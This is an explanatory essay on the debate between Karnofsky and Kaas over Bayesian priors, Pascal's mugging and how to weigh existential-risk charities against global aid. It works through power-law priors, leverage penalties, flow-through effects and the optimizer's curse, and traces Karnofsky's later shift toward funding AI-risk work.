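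The prior probability that a charity saves more than 100,000 lives per million dollars is only one in a million, but this tail is much closer to the tail above 1,000 in expected value than in probability. The average charity under this prior saves 30 lives per million dollars, of which charities above X contribute 30 × √(10/X). That is 3 lives for those above 1,000 and 0.3 for those above 100,000, or 10% and 1% of the prior's expected value. Evidence that favours the rarer tail over the more common one by about ten to one is enough to make the two contribute equally to the expected value.

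A donor choosing between two actual charities needs more evidence than this, because there may already be strong evidence that the aid charity works. Charities that save more than 1,000 lives save 3,000 on average, and those that save more than 100,000 save 300,000. If the aid charity certainly belongs to the first group, the existential risk charity needs a 1 in 100 chance of belonging to the second to match it. Raising that chance from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 takes a likelihood ratio of about 10,000.

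Kaas thought that reasoning could achieve this. A donor can dismiss most of the million charities at a glance and needs only a shortlist of 100 that includes the best one. If donors can pick out the best aid charity in 1,000 with reasonable confidence, perhaps they can also make a useful guess about the best in 1,000 of those. One commenter supported the starting figure by noting that the United States alone has over a million registered nonprofits, and another replied that "isn't a donkey sanctuary" is already evidence. But it is much easier to know what a charity is for than whether it works, and the shortlist helps only if the extraordinary charity is on it.

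The exponent determines how much evidence a larger claim needs. The table compares charities at one level of impact with charities 100 times better.

| Exponent of the power law | How many times rarer the better charities are | Relative evidence needed to count equally |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 10 to 1 |
| 1.1 | 158 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 100 | none |
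| 0.9 | 63 | none: they already count for more |

When the exponent is 1, the tail falls as 1/X, so the lower probability and the higher impact cancel. Above 1, larger impacts contribute less, and the total expected impact is finite. At 1 or below, the total is infinite before the donor looks at any evidence. Kaas cited an article suggesting that exponents near 1 are common, though he noted that people have criticized claims to find power laws everywhere. Karnofsky is right that a tail steeper than 1/X penalizes large claims, but the penalty can be small enough for ordinary evidence to overcome, so passing his test does not settle the choice between charities.

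### Ways out of Pascal's mugging

If the prior's tail falls more slowly, Pascal's mugging returns, because the mugger can name impacts that grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, has this problem. It halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. Yudkowsky explained the difficulty in *Pascal's Muggle* (May 2013). If a mugger offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, the victim can reply that the story takes more than 332 bits to specify, which makes it too improbable to matter. But a short program can also produce 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, and no complexity penalty lowers the probability enough to offset a number that large. The total value of all such possibilities is therefore not finite.

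Karnofsky took this as a reason to reject slow tails. Kaas objected that a probability has to come from a model of the world, so people can't choose one just because it leads to sensible decisions. He went through several other ways to avoid the problem.

One way to resist the mugger is to use a bounded utility function, which sets a ceiling on how good any outcome can be, so the mugger can't promise enough. The function can keep rising as it nears the ceiling. A commenter gave the example 1 − 1/n², where n is the amount of some good and each addition is worth less than the last. Another commenter, letting n be the number of people living good lives, showed that under this function, ten such people for certain are better than a 90% chance of any larger number, because the first is worth 0.99 and the second at most 0.9.

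Karnofsky rejected bounded utility for a related reason. He thought a person should pay $100 for a 1/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, if good evidence supports the figures. If utility is bounded, the chance stops being worth $100 once N is large enough.

Another response is to accept the conclusion and pay the mugger. Kaas said that people who do this should expect more plausible muggers later, perhaps from theories of infinite physics. Private_messaging thought the results would be arbitrary. For example, the simplest theory that connects our actions to an enormous number of lives might be one in which very cold liquid helium destroys the universe, and every altruist would then have to try to shut down low-temperature laboratories.

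Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome properties. On a reckless theory, one should give up any sure thing, however good, for a chance of something enormously better, however small the chance. On a timid theory, one may pass up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Bounded utility is timid, and Karnofsky's rule about the 1/N chance is reckless. A sceptical prior would lead him to disbelieve most muggers' offers, but it would not change what his rule requires when the odds are known.

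The expected benefit of paying a mugger might also be cancelled by the expected harm, if paying is as likely to cause a vast harm as a vast benefit. Kaas asked why the two should be equally likely. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, defend a related answer, modelled on the objection to Pascal's Wager that there are many possible gods. They argue that there are also many possible muggers, and that the one who happens to be speaking deserves no special weight. Yudkowsky had argued that the balance could never be exact, since a promise to save people makes saving them at least slightly more likely than killing them, and the stakes would magnify any difference. Either way, this reply hardly affects the case for tracking asteroids, because nobody has as good a reason to think that tracking them causes extinction as that it prevents it.

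### Hanson's penalty

The economist Robin Hanson offered a reason for a steep prior that does come from a model of the world. If one person decides the fate of X others, only about one person in X can be in that position, so a randomly chosen person has about a 1/X chance of being in it. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty. Before any evidence, the victim expects to save about one life by paying, whatever number the mugger names. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million raises this to a million lives. Yudkowsky also needed a complexity penalty, because infinitely many stories worth one life each would still add up to infinity.

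For a future of 10⁵⁰ lives, the penalty is 10⁻⁵⁰. Yudkowsky commented under Kaas's post that overcoming it takes "just 166 bits of evidence", where each bit doubles the odds. One reader "boggled slightly" at the word "just", because 166 independent bits is a lot for a novel argument. Yudkowsky admitted that the word was strange, but he meant that such evidence can be obtained, unlike the evidence needed for the mugger's largest numbers.

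His later post explains where most of the bits of evidence would come from. He supposed that the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that its fate depends on the roughly 10¹¹ people who have lived on Earth so far. He allowed for up to ten such decisive occasions, which makes the prior chance of being one of these people 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits. A person can get them by looking around a room on Earth, if only people on Earth have experiences like that. Being one of 10,000 people who make a major contribution to saving the future is then less likely by only a further factor of ten million, or about 23 bits.

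This is a good answer to the reader's worry, as long as things are what they seem. Kaas listed some ways they might not be: we may be living in one of many simulations of the past, space colonization may be impossible, a future technology may make extinction almost inevitable, or we may be insane in a way we can't identify. He invited Karnofsky to say which of these he believed and how large a discount it justified. Kaas also pointed out that Hanson's penalty doesn't fully stop the mugger, because a victim who gives even a small, but not astronomically small, probability to Hanson's reasoning being wrong faces the original problem again. And evidence that we live at a decisive time is not evidence that a particular charity will make a difference.

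Yudkowsky also insisted on treating priors and evidence alike. People who accept a prior of 10⁻⁵⁰ can't dismiss strong evidence by saying that experts are overconfident, because the same overconfidence could have produced the prior. Kaas agreed that a confident prior deserves as much suspicion as a confident likelihood. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagined someone who rejects a well-tested theory of physics because it would let our descendants become too numerous. As with Karnofsky's estimate ten standard deviations out, he took the clash between prior and evidence as a reason to re-examine both.

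### Evidence that overturns a tiny prior

Karnofsky denied that assigning something a tiny probability is itself a mistake. If someone offers to generate a random integer between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, at least one number in that range must have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less. If the person then reports that number, this single observation raises the listener's probability for it to over 50%.

He meant this as an objection to Kaas, but Kaas had used a similar example himself. The odds may be billions to one against a given person in a foreign country being an old friend, yet a traveller who meets that friend is soon almost certain who it is. Both men therefore accept that a tiny prior can be reasonable and that evidence can overturn it quickly. They still have to settle how strong the evidence for existential risk charities is.

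The two examples are unusually favourable to belief, because a person who generated a different integer would almost never report this one, and very few strangers look and talk exactly like an old friend. But sincere people do claim to have found an extraordinary charity when the charity achieves little, so the strength of such a claim as evidence depends on how often someone makes an equally convincing case for a charity that doesn't work. Karnofsky's list of past claims that came to nothing is more useful for estimating how often this happens than for justifying an extreme prior, but neither he nor Kaas counted how many of those claims had survived serious criticism before they failed.

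## Counting indirect effects, and what funders went on to do

In his main comparisons, Kaas credits aid only with the lives it saves directly, but credits existential risk charities with a share of the whole future. Beckstead questioned this in a comment on *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. His comment changed the debate more than any other reply did. He proposed two changes to Karnofsky's prior.

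One argument was that the prior should cover all the consequences of an action, including the indirect effects that Beckstead called ripple effects and Karnofsky called flow-through effects. A child saved from malaria may grow up to work, teach and raise children, and some of the effects may last for centuries. If humanity has a large future, even a slight influence on it is worth a great deal, so ordinary charities may be immensely valuable too.

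The other was that the prior should describe how much good a careful person could have expected from the evidence available at the time. Great past successes, such as smallpox eradication and the Green Revolution, would then count against a narrow prior only if a careful person could have expected them to do so much good. Beckstead compared them to stocks that rose far more than others, which count against efficient markets only if investors could have known beforehand that they were underpriced. Shulman's comparison between vaccination and medical charity in rich countries holds up better, because donors can read the evidence on vaccines before they give.

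Karnofsky agreed with the point about consequences and said it was what he had meant. He wrote that his prior concerned the merit of an action relative to other possible actions, not the number of lives saved. He imagined an action A with a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and an action B with a 50% chance of saving one. At face value, A is 2 × 10²⁰ times better. A donor can doubt this ratio without thinking a huge future is impossible, because B may also affect that future. If saving one person has even a 10⁻¹² chance of saving the same 10³⁰ lives, A is only 200 times better.

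This weakens the charge that Karnofsky's priors are extreme, because he only has to believe that enormous gaps between actions are rare. Shulman's doomsday argument fails for the same reason, since many charities could be immensely valuable without any being immensely better than the rest. But a narrow prior on relative merit also needs support, because it assumes that the indirect effects of different actions are roughly similar in size. Karnofsky expected that arguments nobody had thought of yet would mostly bring the options closer together, which may be a sensible rule of thumb, but a donor cannot check it in advance.

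### Hastening space settlement by 25 milliseconds

Kaas learned of the ripple-effect argument partway through writing his essay and tried to quantify one version of it. In this version, aid saves lives, the people saved add to economic growth, growth speeds up technology, and humanity settles space sooner. Kaas took the value of settling sooner from an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. Because the universe is expanding, humanity loses about one of the 6.3 billion galaxies within reach for each year it delays settlement at the speed of light. A year's delay is therefore about as bad as a 1 in 6.3 billion chance of extinction.

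He then supposed that a poor country of 100 million people brings settlement forward by one month in total:

1. Each person's share is one month divided by 100 million, or about 26 milliseconds (Kaas wrote 25).
2. This is worth as much as lowering the risk of extinction by about 1 in 8 billion billion.
3. At $1,000 per life, $1 billion of aid saves a million people. The resulting speed-up is worth as much as lowering the risk by about 1 in 8 trillion.

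Asteroid tracking removed a one-in-a-million risk for $100 million. On these figures, it did about 75 million times as much for the far future as the same amount of aid did by bringing settlement forward. The one-month speedup is a guess, but the country would have to bring settlement forward by about six million years to match asteroid tracking.

Speed could also matter to a donor who counts only people alive today, if future technologies would save people who would otherwise die waiting for them. Kaas estimated that the speed-up from saving one life would save another 1/40 of a life. His inputs give about 1/21 (1.8 deaths per second × 0.026 seconds), so he seems to have left out the 1.8. The correction does not affect his conclusion, because the life saved directly still counts for about twenty times as much as the speed-up.

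### Whether aid makes humanity safer

Aid may also change the chance that humanity survives, and counting this effect could make the gap much smaller. By Kaas's figures, $1,000 of asteroid tracking raised the chance of survival by 1 in 100 billion. The same sum spent on aid saves one person, so aid would match asteroid tracking if each person saved raised the chance by that much. This is not absurd, because seven billion people with an average effect of that size would together change humanity's chances by seven percentage points. But the people saved would need about as much influence as the average person, and their influence would have to improve those chances.

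Aid can't match Salamon's estimate for AI research in this way. At eight lives per dollar, $1,000 raises humanity's chance of survival by more than one in a million. If everyone alive had that much influence on average, the total would be thousands of times 100%. A donor would have to discount her estimate by a factor of about 100,000 to bring it down to the level of asteroid tracking.

Kaas conceded to Beckstead that the gap is "no longer astronomical" once one counts ripple effects on existential risk. He suggested comparing charities by the share of existential risk that a dollar removes. On this measure, he had a weak guess that direct work would beat semi-direct work and a strong guess that it would beat indirect work. His reason was that few people were working on the main causes of the risk and many of their efforts were badly thought through. He called this argument "pretty vague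 and sketchy". His essay makes the better argument that it would be a major coincidence if saving lives in poor countries were also the best way to make humanity safe. Even a donor who hoped to improve safety through growth would probably choose programmes designed for growth.

Beckstead also suspected that global health was not the best choice for shaping the far future, though he did not find this obvious. He described strategies ranging from narrow ones, such as stopping a particular asteroid, to broad ones, such as educating talented young people, and was highly uncertain which kind was better.

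Karnofsky was more hopeful about growth. Kaas had quoted Bostrom's calculation that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Karnofsky replied that a percentage point sounds easy only because of how Bostrom expressed it, and that he knew of no reason to think it easier than speeding up settlement by 10 million years. He is right that lowering the risk that much would be an enormous achievement, but donors can use the same ratio to compare much smaller efforts. A one-year speed-up, for example, is worth lowering the risk by one in a billion.

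His stronger reply was that faster development itself reduces risk. In *Empowerment and Catastrophic Risk*, Karnofsky (2013) argued that development helps people deal with asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. It may make engineered pandemics possible sooner, but it also speeds up the defences against them, which shortens the dangerous period in between. He thought that a large share of the risk came from dangers nobody had yet imagined, and that development would better equip humanity to deal with those too.

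He allowed for an exception when people have identified a danger before the technology exists and have a promising plan that needs time. Slower development could then be safer, but he knew of no compelling example. MIRI believed that advanced AI was such a danger, so the disagreement about growth was partly about AI.

GiveWell's May 2013 blog post *Flow-through effects* supports the optimistic view by citing improvements in nearly every measure of the quality of life since the Industrial Revolution. GiveWell admitted that it had done less empirical research on the question than it would have liked. This record is good evidence that growth makes people better off, but weaker evidence about extinction, since the same period of growth produced nuclear weapons.

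### Donations that could do harm

Karnofsky (2012) had already raised private_messaging's worry that a donation could increase the risk from AI. He argued on LessWrong that the Singularity Institute's ideas, if people accepted them, would make a catastrophe more likely. The institute wanted to learn how to give an extremely powerful AI goals that match human values. Karnofsky thought that even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked such a design, switching the AI on would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster. He preferred AI that works like Google Maps, which calculates and displays the options but leaves people to act.

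Kaas did not try to settle this, but he told donors to check that extra money would not do harm. Shulman's two-variable model would bring the danger into the calculation by multiplying two uncertain quantities:

- The direction of the charity's effect follows a bell curve centred on zero, or at least with a substantial part below zero, where the charity does harm.
- The scale of the effect is always positive and has a thicker tail.

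If the direction and scale of a charity's effect are independent, its expected value is the average direction times the average scale. If the direction averages zero, the expected value is zero at any scale. If it averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, the charity has only a 54% chance of doing good, but its expected value is still a tenth of the average scale, which could be enormous.

Private_messaging doubted that the direction and scale of a charity's effect are independent, because the people most concerned about safety may be concerned partly because they favour a dangerous approach. Suppose a charity is equally likely to have a direction of +1 and a scale of 10, or a direction of −0.5 and a scale of 100. Multiplying the averages, 0.25 and 55, gives about 14, but the true expected value is −20, because the charity does harm in the case where it has the most influence. A donor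 therefore needs to consider how large the effect would be in each case, as well as whether the charity will probably help.

### Where Karnofsky and Kaas agreed

Karnofsky wrote that he had always agreed with the title of Kaas's essay. He thought Bayesian adjustment defeats an existential risk charity only if the charity makes no strong case for its impact and relies on an argument like Pascal's mugging. He believed he and Kaas agreed that the possibility of a vast gain neither proves a charity good nor rules it out. He thought they might disagree about how strong a charity's case has to be, and probably disagreed about whether MIRI had made a strong case.

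Yudkowsky wanted to know who actually believed in arguments of this kind. Karnofsky answered in a January 2014 *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*. When he told MIRI's supporters why its strategy did not convince him, they would reply, "yeah, but if there's even a chance…", and the discussion would end there. He also objected to people who had no idea whether something would happen and concluded that its probability must be at least one in a thousand. Yudkowsky agreed that this was bad reasoning, and Karnofsky said he was not accusing Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser of it.

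Kaas accepted that Karnofsky had never made a general case against existential risk charities, but thought many LessWrong readers had probably taken the 2011 posts as one. He also distinguished the small effect of each dollar from a small chance that the whole effort matters. A single donation to a political campaign or medical research is also unlikely to decide the result, and few people think this makes such donations irrational.

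### How Karnofsky came to fund work on AI risk

GiveWell had begun to widen its scope before Kaas replied. In September 2011, between Karnofsky's two posts, it announced GiveWell Labs, a project open to any kind of giving opportunity. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell Labs, lists 2011 conversations with the Singularity Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and major donor to the institute. In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky advised against giving the institute more money but called existential risk reduction "a fairly promising area for philanthropy". By January 2014, about half of GiveWell Labs' short investigations concerned global catastrophic risks, a wider category that includes disasters short of extinction.

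That June, Karnofsky restated his position on the GiveWell blog without relying on bell curves. He contrasted sequence thinking, in which a person follows one chain of reasoning and acts on the result, with cluster thinking, in which a person weighs several perspectives and limits the influence of any uncertain one. In cluster thinking, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is 10 times better. A donor can therefore reject Pascal's mugging without assuming that vast values are practically impossible, but will also ignore most of a real 100,000-fold difference if the argument for it is uncertain.

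Karnofsky gave a formal version in GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014). He used medians instead of means, because distributions with extremely fat tails had unrealistically high means, and said that his qualitative points applied to both. The choice is awkward in a dispute about expected value, because Kaas's case depends on rare, extreme successes, which raise the mean but barely affect the median.

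In July, Karnofsky (2014) accepted in *The Moral Value of the Far Future* that most of the good people do may come from their effects on future generations. But he gave only limited weight to the argument from astronomical waste, which he thought relied on speculation about a distant future. He argued that people who took clear opportunities to do good had shaped the future better than people who acted on theories about it, and gave the steam engine as an example. One weakness of this comparison is that far more people have pursued ordinary aims than have tried to shape the far future, so they would have more successes even if each attempt had a lower chance of working.

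By September 2016 Karnofsky had become an advocate of work on AI risk, a change he announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) and explained at length in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. In 2012 he had taken the lack of expert support for MIRI as a sign that experts had strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and found that most of their colleagues lacked interest in AI risk but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was then received much better than Karnofsky had expected, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. Reports from a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico convinced Karnofsky that the strong counterarguments he had assumed did not exist. He concluded that no academic field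 had the relevant expertise.

Karnofsky had also changed his view of speculative projects in general. GiveWell Labs had looked at 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, and their number and quality surprised him. Many had come from plans that worked much as their founders intended, with little of the trial and error he had thought necessary. The list is relevant evidence in a dispute about priors, but it does not show how many similar projects failed. Karnofsky recognized this problem but doubted that it explained the whole pattern, because a few large foundations had produced so many of the successes.

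Karnofsky does not mention Kaas's essay in either account. He says the 2014 conversation helped convince him that key MIRI staff did not rely on tiny probabilities and could generally offer positive arguments for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%. He also counts his changing social circle as a minor influence. By then he shared a house with Beckstead, who had joined Open Philanthropy.

In 2015, Open Philanthropy investigated the Future of Life Institute's grant programme for AI safety research and decided to help fund it. The following year, Karnofsky named AI risk as a major priority in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He based the decision on how important the problem was, how few people were working on it and how much progress seemed possible. He still thought that people with little time to investigate could reasonably choose GiveWell's top charities, and he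 rejected the claim that caring about future generations makes that choice irrational.

Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky left it in April 2024 and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Amodei, who helped with the 2011 post, is Anthropic's chief executive.

### The optimizer's curse

Karnofsky's adjustment also became part of a debate about the optimizer's curse. When a donor compares many rough estimates and picks the highest, that estimate is usually too high, even if every estimate is unbiased, because it probably came first partly through an error in its favor. Suppose 100 charities have true values that follow Karnofsky's normal prior, with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates have errors with the same standard deviation. The highest estimate will be about 3.5 on average, but the charity behind it will be worth only about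 1.8. Karnofsky's formula corrects for this by halving the estimate.

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's August 2011 post, together with an article by Muehlhauser, as a proposed solution to the optimizer's curse, although Karnofsky had not mentioned the curse directly. A wrong-way reduction replaces a messy problem with one that looks neater but is harder to solve, which in this case is finding the prior. If the donor in the example wrongly thinks the prior's standard deviation is 2, the formula lowers the top estimate only to 2.8, whereas a standard deviation of 0.5 would lower it to 0.7.

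None of these priors changes which of the 100 charities the donor should choose, because the formula shrinks all the estimates by the same fraction. Adjusting for a prior can change the order only when some estimates are rougher than others. Estimates for aid and existential risk differ in this way, so the prior matters most when comparing the two, which is also where donors have the least experience to base a prior on.

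The value of the future needs a similar check, because even a steady, moderate risk of extinction would greatly reduce it. If every later century carries a 10% risk of extinction, humanity will survive for nine more centuries on average. With ten billion births per century, that is about 90 billion future lives. Asteroid tracking would then do about as much good per dollar as aid if aid saves a life for $1,000, as Kaas assumes, and about five times as much if saving a life takes $5,000.
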